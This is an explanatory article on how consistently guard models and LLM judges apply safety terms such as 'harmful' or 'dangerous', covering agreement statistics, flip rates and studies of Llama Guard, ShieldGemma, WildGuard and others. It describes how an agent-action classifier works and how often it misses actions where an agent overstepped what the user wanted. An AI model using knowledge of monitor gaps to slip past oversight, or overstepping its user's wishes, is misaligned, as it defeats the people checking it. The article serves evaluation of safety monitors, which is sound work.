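# How consistently guard models apply one written safety term

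## What a guard model does with a word such as "harmful", and how disagreement is counted

A guard model is a classifier, often a fine-tuned language model, that labels a prompt, a reply or a proposed action as allowed or not allowed. Developers use guard models to check what goes into and comes out of chatbots and, increasingly, agents, which are language models that can run commands, edit files or send messages on a person's behalf. A general language model can do the same checking if a developer gives it a written policy and asks for a verdict, and it is then called an LLM judge.

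The policies prohibit "harmful" content, "dangerous" commands or "hateful" speech, but these ordinary words have no fixed test. Two guard models can therefore apply the same rule to the same item and return opposite verdicts (final labels such as safe or unsafe, allow or block). A single guard model can also give different verdicts on the same item when someone rephrases the rule or just runs the check again. If the item has a right answer, one of the two verdicts is an error, either a miss, where the guard lets a violating item through, or a false block, where it stops an acceptable one.

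A raw count of such conflicts combines four causes. The guards may define the word differently. The item may be borderline, meaning that informed people disagree about whether the word applies. The verdict may change with phrasing that doesn't affect the meaning. Language models can also give different answers to an identical input by chance. A shared definition would greatly reduce conflicts of the first kind but not those due to chance, so a figure such as "the guards disagreed on 8% of items" has little use until someone breaks it down by cause.

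### One command, from policy to action

Suppose the rule is "block any dangerous command", and an agent helping a programmer with a broken build proposes `rm -rf build/`. This command permanently deletes the `build` folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation. Programmers routinely delete such folders because they hold compiler output, which the next compilation recreates. But if someone has left the only copy of a file there, the command destroys it.

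The guard model receives the rule, the command and some context. How much context it receives is a design choice that matters in this case. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from the AI company Anthropic, describes a working guard for the company's programming agent, Claude Code. Shell commands go to a classifier that receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that they cannot lead the classifier to a bad decision, and removes tool outputs because they could contain hostile instructions. If the agent had listed the folder beforehand and found only compiled files, the classifier would not receive that list.

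Next, the guard turns its input into a score. Meta's Llama Guard begins its output with "safe" or "unsafe". Inan, Upasani and colleagues explained in *Llama Guard* (2023) that the probability of that first token (the unit of text a language model writes in) can serve as the score.

A guard model turns a score into a verdict by applying a threshold, and an item that scores at or above it counts as a violation. *CARE* (2026), a checker for shell commands, applies several tests to commands that have already drawn a warning. It denies a command outright if a rule from its catalogue matches with a weighted confidence of at least 0.80, if the command has a semantic score of at least 0.70 and belongs to a high-risk class such as "destructive", or if the command accesses a sensitive path. If none of these conditions is met, the case goes to an LLM judge, which denies by default when uncertain. For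 example, if deleting the build folder drew a warning, was placed in a high-risk class and had a semantic score of 0.71, CARE would deny it outright. At 0.69, other things equal, the LLM judge would decide.

The final label does not show how close the decision was. *ProbGuard* (2026) criticises existing guards for reducing an inherently uncertain assessment to one discrete label. Whether the scores match real frequencies of harm (their calibration) is a separate problem.

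Claude Code's guard has no visible numerical threshold, but the level of caution in the prompt's final instruction serves the same purpose. A first stage answers yes or no in a single token, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If it answers yes, a second stage gets the same prompt with a final instruction to reason carefully instead. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, Anthropic measured false blocks of 8.5% after the first stage and 0.4% after both. On 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped what the user wanted, misses rose from 6.6% to 17%. The block rules were the same in both stages, but the change in wording does not explain the whole shift, because the second stage also adds reasoning and can only release what the first stage has caught. The sample of 52 actions is also small.

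When the guard blocks an action in Claude Code, the system tells the agent to look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it asks the human what to do, or ends the process if no human is available. A false block on the build folder therefore usually leads to one retry. If a guard returns nothing usable, the system's default either lets the action proceed (fail-open) or stops it (fail-closed). Users see less and less of this process. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced that the classifier now replaces the permission prompt by default on the company's Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans.

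### Built-in definitions and policies in the prompt

A guard model's definition of harm depends on how its developers built it. Inan and colleagues started from six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, guns and illegal weapons, controlled substances, suicide and self-harm, and criminal planning. For each, they wrote guidelines for distinguishing acceptable from unacceptable text. Meta's in-house red team (staff who probe models for weaknesses) used these guidelines to label 13,997 prompts and responses, and Inan and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on three quarters of them. None of the six categories covers deleting files such as the build folder, so a verdict of "safe" from this guard would give no information about whether the command is harmful.

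Older classifiers are even further removed from the written rule. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a traditional safety classifier never sees the policy. It learns from thousands of examples that people have labelled under the policy, and infers the boundary between safe and unsafe content from what the unsafe examples have in common. Its working definition therefore comes from the labels, and rewriting the policy doesn't change how the classifier behaves until the company trains a new one.

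OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes two inputs, a policy and the content to check, and returns a conclusion with its reasoning. A developer can paste in "block any dangerous command", or three pages on what "dangerous" means, and change either the next day. LLM judges work the same way. But OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can still do better than a guard that reasons directly from the policy.

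The two types overlap in practice. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* counts Llama Guard among the "prebaked" guards, which have a built-in definition of unsafe, but Llama Guard also takes a list of categories in its prompt. During training, Inan and colleagues dropped categories from that list at random and changed an example's label to "safe" when the category it violated was gone, so that the model would judge only by the categories in the prompt. A developer can supply a different list, but only testing can show how far it displaces what the model learned from Meta's labels.

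Some disagreement between guards with built-in lists of categories is inevitable because the lists differ. Inan and colleagues noted that Perspective API, an older tool for scoring toxic comments, has no category for weapons. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) compares 14 open guards, whose lists range from four categories (ShieldGemma) to 23 (Nemotron Safety). When two such guards disagree about a question on rifles, the reason may be only that one guard's list covers rifles and the other's does not. Guards with the same categories can still disagree about what counts as a violation within a category.

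### Ambiguity, vagueness and exactly written rules

Even when two guard models read the same policy sentence, a word in it can cause problems because it is ambiguous or vague. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) defines the two separately. A term is ambiguous if it has several discrete meanings. "Harmful" may refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm, and a reader has to choose one. A term is vague if it has one meaning with an unclear boundary, as "tall" does, since there is no exact height at which a person becomes tall. Some words, such as "harmful", are both. Even after a reader chooses emotional harm, it is often unclear whether a particular remark causes it.

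"Dangerous" is ambiguous in the same way as "harmful". It can mean that a command destroys data, that it reaches outside the project, or that it weakens the machine's defences. Deleting the build folder is dangerous only in the first sense. A guard model that uses that sense blocks the command, and one that uses either of the others allows it, though both apply their definitions correctly. A policy author can prevent this disagreement by stating which meaning they intend.

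Suppose the author does so, and now forbids "commands that destroy data irreversibly". One build folder takes two minutes to regenerate, another takes nine hours on rented machines, and a third depends on a library version its maintainers have since withdrawn. At some point in this series the loss stops being reversible in any useful sense, but the new definition doesn't specify where. Adding more definitions only moves this vagueness elsewhere. Anthropic describes its own classifier as a block on actions that are "irreversible, destructive, or aimed outside your environment". The ordinary build folder is a fair test of that wording because deleting it is destructive on a plain reading, usually reversible, and well inside the environment.

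Gur-Arieh and colleagues treat the two together because most of the risks they discuss arise from both. They are concerned about "ambiguity collapse", in which a language model adopts one of several legitimate readings of a term and bypasses the discussion through which people would normally settle its meaning. They concede that models must often pick a reading to be useful, and a guard model always must, since it has to output a label. But if two guards happen to adopt the same reading of "dangerous", they will agree almost perfectly, and the agreement figure will not show that both left out another reading.

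OpenAI recommends that policy writers include a section of definitions, give short examples of content that does and doesn't violate the policy, and avoid words like "generally" or "usually". Definitions reduce ambiguity. Borderline examples reduce the number of unclear cases, and OpenAI suggests sending the rest to a human reviewer.

An author can go further and write the rule in a formal language. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, designed one for agents. Each rule has a trigger (the event that sets it off), a check (the conditions that must hold) and an enforcement (what happens next). In this notation the running example would look as follows:

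```
rule @block_dangerous_command
trigger before_action
check is_destructive_cmd
enforce stop
end
```

A computer can parse this rule and execute it identically every time, but the difficulty of interpreting "destructive" remains in `is_destructive_cmd`, which Wang and colleagues describe as a test of whether the command is destructive, with `rm` as their example. A programmer might implement the test as a list of command names. The verdicts would then be perfectly consistent but often wrong, because every `rm` would count as destructive, including the routine deletion of a build folder. If a language model performs the test instead, it can consider what the folder contains and what the user asked for, but using that judgement makes the verdicts inconsistent again. The rule specifies exactly what happens once the condition is true, but it doesn't ensure that two guards, or one guard on two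 days, will find the condition true of the same commands.

Claude Code has both fixed rules and rules written in ordinary language. According to Anthropic's configuration documentation, an administrator's fixed deny rules block an action before the classifier runs, and nothing later can override them. The classifier has to interpret the block rules and exceptions written in ordinary language.

### Percentage agreement and Cohen's kappa

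The simplest measure of consistency between two guards is percentage agreement, the share of items on which they return the same verdict. Suppose guards A and B check the same 1,000 commands. Each flags 100 as dangerous, including 60 that both flag.

| | B flags | B allows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flags | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| A allows | 40 | 860 | 900 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The guards agree on 60 + 860 = 920 commands, or 92%. Most of this agreement comes from the 860 commands that neither flags. Even a guard that allowed everything would agree with A on 90%.

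Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen published in 1960, subtracts the agreement that chance would produce. If A and B each flagged one command in ten at random, both would flag the same command 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, and both would allow it 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 82%. Kappa divides the agreement above chance by the most that was possible above chance:

kappa = (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.10 / 0.18 = 0.56

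Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance level gives 0. The guard that allows everything scores exactly 0 against A, for all its 90%.

Of the 140 commands that at least one guard flagged, both flagged 60 (43%), A alone flagged 40, and B alone flagged 40. When A blocks a programmer's command, there is a 40% chance that B would have allowed it.

Kappa depends heavily on how common flags are. If A and B each flagged 500 of the 1,000 commands and still agreed on 92%, chance agreement would fall to 50% and kappa would rise to 0.84. A kappa measured on a benchmark in which half the items are violations is therefore a poor guide to live traffic in which very few are. Kappa also does not show the direction of the conflicts. Suppose B flags 200 commands, including all 100 of A's. Agreement is then 90%, chance agreement 74% and kappa 0.62, slightly higher than in the original table. All 100 conflicts arise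 because B is stricter, and a higher threshold for B might remove most of them. In the original table the conflicts split evenly, 40 each way, so a difference in overall strictness cannot explain them.

Published studies often report only the percentage of items on which judges agree. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) compared four small commercial language models as judges of agent behaviour. Pairs of judges agreed on between 63% and 88% of identical items. Agreement of 63% is poor for a choice between two labels. Agreement of 88% could be solid or mediocre, depending on how many items each judge flagged.

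### Equally accurate guards that conflict

Developers usually choose a guard by accuracy, the share of its verdicts that match the labels in a test set, but two equally accurate guards are not necessarily interchangeable. If two guards are each 90% accurate on 1,000 items, each makes 100 errors. Because there are only two labels, the guards agree whenever both are wrong. They therefore never disagree if their errors fall on the same 100 items, and they disagree on 200 items, or 20%, if they share no errors. If their errors were independent, they would be expected to disagree on 18% of items. In general, disagreement can be as low as the difference between the two error rates and, for guards that are right more often than wrong, as high as their sum.

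Harsh and colleagues ran 14 guards on the same 79,331 items, 54.7% of which were labeled unsafe. Qwen Guard, from Alibaba, and DynaGuard had similar accuracy, 0.70 and 0.71, but the precision and recall in the results table imply that Qwen Guard flagged about 67% of the items and DynaGuard about 47%. Even if Qwen Guard flagged every item that DynaGuard did, the two must have disagreed on at least 19% of the items. The paper's confusion matrices do not match its table and would put this minimum nearer 14%.

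Much of that gap arises because Harsh and colleagues counted Qwen Guard's third label, "controversial", as unsafe. Had they counted it as safe, the guard would have flagged roughly 29% of the items, by the same arithmetic. All the safe items come from one collection, whose labels are based on an automatic toxicity score with a cut-off at 0.5, so accuracy here partly means agreement with another classifier.

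Equally good classifiers may conflict, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. The idea predates today's guard models, and earlier work had found it in predictions of income and repeat offending. Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) studied it in the moderation of online speech in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*. They took a language model for detecting toxic text and fine-tuned it 40 times on the same data, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting values of the final layer and the order of the training examples. They discarded five models that performed worse than a publicly available reference model and tested the other 35 on four collections of text.

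At least two of the 35 models gave conflicting verdicts on 34% of the items, while a pair of models disagreed on 8.3% of items on average. The pairwise figure is the right comparison for two guards in a deployed system, because the first figure can only grow as researchers add models. A smaller trial, with 16 versions of another model trained on a different dataset, gave 24% and 6.9%. Within each trial, all the models had the same definition of toxicity, policy and training examples. A developer who trained only one of them could not have known which of its verdicts another seed would have reversed.

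Gomez and colleagues also asked whether the models merely reproduced disagreement among the people who had labelled the texts. In part they did, since conflicts were more frequent where the labellers had been divided. But conflicts also occurred on texts that every labeller had judged the same way, so borderline items cannot account for all of them. The classifiers were small by current standards and not very accurate on most of the test data. The reference model was right on 83% of items in the collection it came from, but on only 58% to 68% in the three others. Weak classifiers make more errors and so have more chances to disagree, which is why the exact percentages should not be carried over to the guard models of 2026. The same reasoning still applies to any classifier that makes errors.

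### Flips, jitter and excess flip rate

The measures so far compare two guards. The flip rate measures the consistency of a single guard. It is the share of items on which the guard's verdict flips, meaning that it changes when something that should not matter has changed. For example, a guard's verdict flips if it allows `rm -rf build/` under "block any dangerous command" but blocks it under "any dangerous command must be blocked".

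A flip need not come from the new wording. Language models can vary between runs even at temperature zero, the setting that removes deliberate randomness from their output. Weng and colleagues therefore ran each identical prompt three times and compared the verdicts in pairs. If the runs give allow, allow and block, two of the three pairs differ. The average share of differing pairs over all items is the jitter, and subtracting it from the flip rate gives the excess flip rate:

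excess flip rate = flip rate under the rewording − jitter

Subtracting jitter, the rate at which verdicts change when the same wording is repeated, can reverse a ranking. Across rewordings that human annotators had certified as equivalent, GPT-5.4-mini changed about 7.9% of its verdicts and Claude Haiku 4.5 about 4.3%. Their jitter was 6.8% and 0.7%, which leaves excess flip rates of 1.1% for GPT-5.4-mini and 3.6% for Claude Haiku. Only the second is statistically distinguishable from zero. The first rate rests on 500 items and the second on 200, so the comparison is not quite like for like. Most of GPT-5.4-mini's changes reflected general instability, while Claude Haiku was mostly stable until the policy was reworded. The excess rate can also fall below zero, when a rewording produces fewer changes than repetition does, and a slightly negative value is best read as no measurable effect.

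An excess flip rate is an average over many items, so the programmer cannot use it to determine whether the wording or chance changed the verdict on a particular command. That would require running both versions of the policy on that command many times.

Jitter accounts for chance but leaves borderline items in the count. To separate these out, Weng and colleagues used ASSEBench, a collection of agent records that human annotators had labelled twice, once by a strict standard and once by a lenient one. An item counts as ambiguous if its two labels differ. Only about 10% of the safety records in ASSEBench are ambiguous, but the researchers made them half of their main sample from it (150 of 300) to have enough to analyse. If judges change their verdicts more often on ambiguous items, the overall flip rates from that sample will be higher than the same judges would show on the whole collection.

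## Guard models that carry their own definition of harm

A developer who uses a guard model such as Llama Guard with its default settings also adopts the definition of harm it learned in training. Researchers can measure how much these built-in definitions differ by running several guards on the same text and comparing their verdicts.

### Three guards on the same answers

In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) ran three widely used guards on 6,920 chatbot answers. They mainly studied retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model answers from documents supplied by a search system. They put 346 harmful questions to five small open models in four ways: without documents, with a Wikipedia article containing the harmful answer, with articles on the same topic that lacked it, and with unrelated articles.

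Each guard had a different definition of harm. Llama Guard 3 uses a list of hazards from MLCommons, a consortium of companies and researchers. Google's ShieldGemma gives separate scores for dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit material, and the researchers counted an answer as unsafe if any of the four scores exceeded 0.5. WildGuard, from the research institute Allen AI, covers privacy, misinformation, harmful language and malicious uses.

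Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.66 between Llama Guard and WildGuard, but only 0.47 and 0.48 for the two pairs that included ShieldGemma. Yet the three guards flagged similar shares of the answers: 14% for Llama Guard, 17% for ShieldGemma and 20% for WildGuard.

Allowing for rounding, the kappas and flag rates imply that Llama Guard and WildGuard gave opposite verdicts on about 10% of the answers, Llama Guard and ShieldGemma on about 14%, and WildGuard and ShieldGemma on nearly 16%. At least one guard flagged about 26% of the answers, but all three flagged only about 7%. Replacing Llama Guard with ShieldGemma would raise the overall flag rate by less than three percentage points but change about one verdict in seven.

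The flag rates by topic show how this happens.

| Topic of the question | Llama Guard | ShieldGemma | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and scams | 14.8% | 0.2% | 16.2% |
| Financial crimes | 17.2% | 0.8% | 23.0% |
| Cyberattacks | 24.0% | 4.2% | 22.2% |
| Chemical weapons | 15.8% | 33.0% | 19.0% |
| Assault and battery | 8.2% | 26.0% | 23.0% |
| Hate speech | 15.5% | 16.5% | 25.0% |
| All 20 topics | 14.1% | 16.9% | 19.6% |

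Each of the six topics in the table has about 400 answers. The percentages correspond to 59 flags from Llama Guard and one from ShieldGemma on fraud, and to 63 and 132 on chemical weapons. ShieldGemma's 58 fewer flags on fraud and 69 more on chemical weapons nearly cancel in the total. Similar rates within a topic are also weak evidence that the models agree. On hate speech, Llama Guard and ShieldGemma flagged about 62 and 66 answers, which could be almost the same answers or completely different ones.

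Indira Saravanan and Fraser also report agreement of 0.56 among four raters, using Fleiss's kappa, which measures agreement among more than two raters. Three of the raters are guards, and the fourth is the language model Claude Opus 4.7, which recorded whether each answer conveyed the same specific information as a reference answer. The 0.56 therefore mixes agreement about harm with agreement about accuracy. This makes little difference to the figure, since the published rates and pairwise kappas imply about 0.54 for the three guards alone. WildGuard's agreement with Claude's accuracy labels was 0.67, slightly higher than its agreement with either of the other guards.

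Two human annotators checked the accuracy label on 100 answers and agreed with it closely, but the guards' verdicts had no comparable check. The experiment was also run only once, with small versions of the guards. Still, when Indira Saravanan and Fraser averaged over many answers, the differences between chatbots and between conditions looked broadly the same whichever guard they used. This supports using guards for such comparisons, even though they conflict on individual answers. Those conflicts matter more to someone whose message a guard has blocked than to a researcher comparing averages.

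### Harms missing from a guard's list

None of ShieldGemma's four policies covers fraud, which probably explains why it flagged almost nothing on that topic. A missing category can't explain Llama Guard's low rate on assault, because the MLCommons list includes violent crime. The researchers adapted their topics from an MLCommons list, so Llama Guard had the definition closest to the benchmark's, but it still flagged the fewest answers.

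Gaps in coverage matter more when the rules come from outside the usual lists of harmful content. In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected over 150 policy documents from companies, professional bodies and governments and used GPT-4o to extract rules from them. For each rule, they had a language model with weak safety training write examples that broke it, then had each example rewritten into a safe one on the same subject. One subset uses rules from the EU AI Act and covers practices such as subliminal manipulation and bias in insurance.

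Kang and colleagues scored 19 guards by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged items that are violations) and recall (the share of violations that the guard flags). On the EU AI Act subset, F1 ranged from 0 to 67.9 out of 100. The smaller ShieldGemma and an older OpenAI moderation service scored 0 because they flagged essentially none of the violating examples. The 3B version of IBM's Granite Guardian scored highest.

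Even the top score, Granite Guardian's, is weak. If half the examples are violations, as the paired construction implies, a guard that flagged everything would have 50% precision and 100% recall, for an F1 of 66.7, which is only about one point below Granite Guardian's.

Newer versions of a guard don't necessarily cover more of these rules either. The first Llama Guard scored 13.0 on the EU AI Act subset, the second scored 47.8, the 8B version of the third scored 37.0, and the fourth scored 5.3. Llama Guard 4 scored 83.5 on the cybersecurity examples in the same benchmark, so it can detect violations of some written rules very well. Its low score on the EU AI Act more likely reflects what its definition of harm covers than a general weakness.

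Meta did not build Llama Guard 4 to enforce the EU AI Act, so these results don't make it a faulty guard. But if a company uses it to enforce those rules, violating text still gets through. The examples are also uncertain evidence. Language models both extracted the rules and wrote the text, so an example may break its rule less clearly than its label implies.

### Different boundaries within hate speech

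In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) tested how much systems differ within a single category, hate speech, using sentences built from a template. Each hostile sentence began with "all" or "some", named one of 125 groups, and continued with a hostile phrase. Most also ended with a call for exclusion or harm, ranging from mild to specific. The test set had 958,500 hostile sentences, plus enough positive and neutral ones to bring the total to over 1.3 million.

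They ran seven systems on these sentences: moderation services from OpenAI and Mistral, four general language models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3), and Perspective API. They gave the general models no definition of hate speech, to see how each model applied the term without one. All seven systems produced a score between 0 and 1, or output that the researchers could treat as such a score.

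Mistral's moderation service had the highest average score on the hostile sentences, 0.943, and Perspective API the lowest, 0.514. The range of the systems' averages varied by target group. Every group appeared in the same 7,668 hostile sentences, so a difference between a system's averages for two groups comes almost entirely from the words that name the groups. For "woke people", the averages ranged from 0.417 (OpenAI's moderation service) to 0.943 (Mistral's). For Christians they ranged from 0.588 to 0.970, and for the most severe slur against Black people from 0.810 to 1.0. For 98 of the 125 groups, the standard deviation across the seven systems exceeded 0.2.

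Scores were highest, and varied least, for the groups that anti-discrimination rules usually protect. The average over all systems was 0.822 for groups defined by sexual orientation and 0.786 for race, but 0.557 for groups defined by education and 0.500 for interest groups such as animal rights activists. This gap could reflect bias, or the systems could be correctly applying a common definition of hate speech. Fasching and Lelkes define it as speech that disparages people for protected characteristics, which do not usually include an interest in animal rights. A guard that follows this definition should score a hostile sentence about activists lower than the same sentence about a religion.

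Most of these comparisons concern scores, and two services can score a sentence very differently yet reach the same verdict. Fasching and Lelkes inferred from the results that Mistral's service flags sentences scoring above 0.629 and OpenAI's flags those above about 0.40. Each service's average score for "woke people" is above its threshold, although the scores for individual sentences may not be. Conversely, if a sentence scored 0.5 on both services, only OpenAI's would flag it. The general models had no fixed threshold. The score at which Mistral Large began to classify a sentence as hate speech was estimated at about 0.4 when the target was Christians and above 0.6 for slurs against Black people. This estimate is uncertain because the model often refused to score sentences containing slurs.

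The positive sentences produced some of the largest gaps between systems. Mistral's service scored praise for members of the Ku Klux Klan above 0.99, while OpenAI's scored it 0.03. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored positive sentences containing a slur for Black people between 0.855 and 0.998, while OpenAI's service scored them between 0.018 and 0.142. The systems differed in whether they treated a slur as hateful in itself or only when the sentence attacks someone. A written policy could settle that question, but the researchers did not supply one.

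The study used artificial sentences, and companies have since replaced its general models with newer ones. It also had no human verdicts to show which system was closer to ordinary judgement. The researchers are extending the work to compare the systems with human perceptions, according to their school, the Annenberg School for Communication at the University of Pennsylvania.

Human judgements are available for a related problem, reclaimed slurs, which members of the targeted community use among themselves with pride or affection. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) compared such judgements with the output of four guards, four general language models and Perspective API. It used 300 social media posts, 100 for each of three slurs (one racist, one homophobic and one sexist). At least five people from the relevant community had judged each post, and majorities considered about 59%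 of the posts to be reclaimed uses.

Across the three slurs, kappa between each system and the community majority ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. A negative kappa means less agreement than expected by chance. Agreement was lowest for the racist slur, where almost every system was below zero, and highest for the sexist one. As a group, the guards did no better or worse than the general models.

WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post and nearly every derogatory one, so its verdicts barely distinguished the two. But Allen AI designed it to judge conversations with chatbots, and Chance and Chang had to convert its label "harmful request" into "derogatory". They did the same with Llama Guard's "unsafe", which doesn't necessarily indicate whether a slur is reclaimed.

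The annotators were also told to suppose that the author belonged to the community, while guards such as WildGuard and Llama Guard saw only the text, which often doesn't reveal who wrote it. The same words could be an attack if an outsider wrote them, so some of the measured disagreement may come from missing information about the author. Results for OpenAI's moderation model are even harder to use, because the paper describes it as returning only scores but also analyses written explanations attributed to it.

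Chance and Chang compared some verdicts with the guards' own policies. Llama Guard's hate category covers content that "demeans or dehumanizes" people because of characteristics such as race. Chance and Chang argue that a community's reclaimed use of a slur does neither on a faithful reading, yet Llama Guard often flagged such use, especially of the racist and homophobic slurs. If the post made clear that its author belonged to the community, flagging it would be an error by Llama Guard's own definition. ShieldGemma's policy is less clear, because it prohibits racial slurs but permits positive references to protected groups.

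ShieldGemma reads its policy from the prompt, so the researchers added a statement that reclaimed language is not a violation. The average probability ShieldGemma assigned to a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. F1 for recognising reclaimed use rose from 0.45 to 0.64. Chance and Chang attribute this gain to generally lower scores, not to a better distinction between the two uses. The larger fall for reclaimed posts suggests that the statement may also have had a small effect specific to reclaimed use, but it made ShieldGemma more likely to miss real abuse.

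### Errors and differences of policy

Harsh and colleagues compared 14 open guards on a benchmark with a label for every item, and recall ranged from 15.8% for MetaHateBERT to 84.0% for Qwen Guard. An unflagged item is not necessarily a miss, so whether this range is alarming, or shows which guards are wrong, depends on how the researchers chose and labelled the 79,331 items.

They drew on four public collections and kept only items in eight categories: violence, hate speech, suicide and self-harm, sexual content, harassment, profanity, threats and health misinformation. They removed items about cybercrime, terrorism, weapons, financial crime and privacy. About 85% of the remaining items are prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, whose automatic toxicity labels come from Perspective API. Human annotators labelled another 11,553 items. The last 257 are requests from two collections that test whether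 chatbots refuse, and all count as unsafe.

Nearly three quarters of the unsafe items therefore got their label from another classifier's score. When Harsh and colleagues raised the cut-off for that score from 0.5 to 0.7, the unsafe share of the benchmark fell from 54.7% to 24.5%. Qwen Guard's verdicts stayed the same, but its recall rose from 84% to 92% and its precision fell from 69% to 34%. Qwen Guard would have ranked tenth, with a recall of 46.75%, if its "controversial" label had counted as safe.

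The results by category suggest that differences in policy account for part of the range. Llama Guard found 81% of the violent items but only 12% of the profane ones, while EthicalEye, a small text classifier, found 19% of the violent items and 92% of the profane ones. A simple explanation for Llama Guard's profanity result is that its definition does not treat swearing as a hazard. None of the six categories in its first version did. Harsh and colleagues suggest instead that Llama Guard relies on keywords and misses implicit harm. That explanation fits badly, because swear words are among the easiest things to find by keyword, and the paper's figures for "implicit" harm match the average for harassment, profanity and threats.

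Other results look more like errors. MetaHateBERT's developers built it to detect hate speech, which explains why it missed most items in other categories, but it also found only 20% of the hate speech. Four of the five guards with the highest overall recall flagged all 154 requests from StrongREJECT, one of the two collections that test refusal, while Qwen Guard flagged 84. The requests concern violence, sexual content, hate and harassment, and Qwen Guard found most of the violent, sexual and hateful items across the benchmark. Its definition evidently covers these subjects, so a difference in policy probably doesn't explain why it missed the other 70 requests.

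This kind of inference requires knowing something about the guard's definition as well as its label. Indira Saravanan and Fraser read some of the accurate answers that their guards had not flagged and thought that many, typically about historical events and nonviolent crimes, probably deserved a flag. They were judging by their own standard, and ShieldGemma has no policy on fraud. If two guards label an answer about fraud differently, then, either one may be wrong, or neither.

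When Alibaba's developers built Qwen Guard, they also found that public datasets and existing guards follow different policies. These differences make scores from different benchmarks hard to compare. For example, Llama Guard's recall against toxicity scores and its F1 against the EU AI Act measure agreement with different definitions. To separate errors from policy differences, researchers need either reference verdicts from people applying the guard's own policy or judges that all use the same policy text.

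## Guard models given the same written policy

Giving every guard the same policy text eliminates disagreements caused by a category missing from one guard's list. The other causes remain, and guards may also interpret the text differently or fail to apply part of it. Researchers have mostly studied this with LLM judges, because guards with a built-in definition do not reliably apply a new one.

### Two models applying Bluesky's policy

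The social network Bluesky publishes its posts along with the labels its moderation service gives them. For *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), Majumdar, Paul and colleagues drew 4,000 of these posts in four equal sets: random posts, posts that Bluesky had labelled, unlabelled posts that closely resembled the labelled ones, and posts from verified organisations such as news media and universities. Two of the researchers independently labelled every post using Bluesky's definitions, and a third settled most of their disagreements.

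The models' prompt contained a policy of about 3,000 words, which the researchers divided into 177 rules. Eleven define the labels, such as "porn", "rude" or "threat". Another 88 come from Bluesky's community guidelines and give the reasons for moderating, and 78 specify what each label covers and exempts. Bluesky does not publish the detailed instructions its human moderators use, so the researchers had a language model draft many of these 78 rules from the documentation of Hive, the commercial image classifier Bluesky relies on. The text therefore only approximates the policy in force.

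Each model picked one label per post, with "no moderation" among the options. Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, two open models, generally agreed with each other more than other pairs did. Their agreement was lowest on the posts that Bluesky had labelled, at 0.78 on Gwet's AC1. Like kappa, this measure subtracts chance agreement, but it falls less sharply when one label dominates. With eleven labels, it allows for at most 9% agreement by chance, so 0.78 means that the models chose the same label for about 80% of these posts. Many of the conflicts concerned the type of violation. The published precision and recall imply that Gemma left about 70 of the 1,000 posts unflagged and Qwen about 90, so they disagreed about whether to flag a post in at most about 16% of cases.

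After each verdict on these posts, the researchers asked the model for the exact policy passages that supported it. Gemma never cited half of the 177 rules, and Qwen never cited 48%. The two models' citations were more similar when they chose the same label. The rank correlation between their citation counts was 0.82 when their labels matched and 0.58 when they differed. Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and increases as they differ more, rose from 0.08 for matching labels to 0.36 for different ones.

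When Gemma and Qwen disagreed on adult content, Gemma often chose "sexual", or "figurative" for drawings, and cited the rules for those labels, while Qwen chose "porn" and cited the definition of that label. When they disagreed on crude language, Gemma often chose "rude" and cited the definition, while Qwen labelled the post safe and cited the exceptions, which permit crude words that do not attack a person or group. One post directed the same crude insult at Christ and at the reader. Gemma labelled it as intolerance towards Christians, and Qwen labelled it as rude.

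Majumdar and colleagues take the citations as a sign that the models judged by different parts of the policy, but this evidence is weaker than it looks because the models gave their citations after the verdict. A model that has just chosen "porn" will naturally quote the definition of porn. When a model had labelled a post safe, the prompt also told it to quote text explaining why the content was allowed, and for a crude post, the policy offers little such text apart from its exceptions. The citations record how each model justified its label but don't establish that a different reading of the rules produced it.

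Two of the researchers then reviewed each conflict. They judged which model had made the better decision and, separately, which had better supported its own decision from the policy. They could also answer "both" or "neither". The reviewers agreed poorly overall, with a kappa of 0.27 for decisions and 0.25 for support, but the results varied by type of conflict. Where Gemma had chosen "sexual" and Qwen "porn", the reviewers preferred Gemma's decision in 89% of cases, and where Gemma had chosen "figurative", they preferred it in 62%. Where the models were split between "rude" and safe, the two reviewers preferred the same decision in only 40% of cases. Qwen therefore probably misapplied the definition of porn, while the definition of "rude" left room for either verdict. Both reviewers had helped to write the study, and no professional moderator took part.

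More detailed rules, which explained what each label covers, raised agreement between most pairs of models. Adding only the reasons for moderating changed agreement little and sometimes lowered it slightly. The detailed rules also roughly halved the share of posts that the models flagged.

### Three judges and OpenAI's Model Spec

Most of Bluesky's rules concern particular kinds of content. OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, also contains general principles that a reader has to weigh against one another. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave the full document to Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and asked each to judge whether 5,000 responses from OpenAI's models complied with it. Each model could answer "compliant", "non-compliant" or "ambiguous",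 and the researchers counted the last two as problematic.

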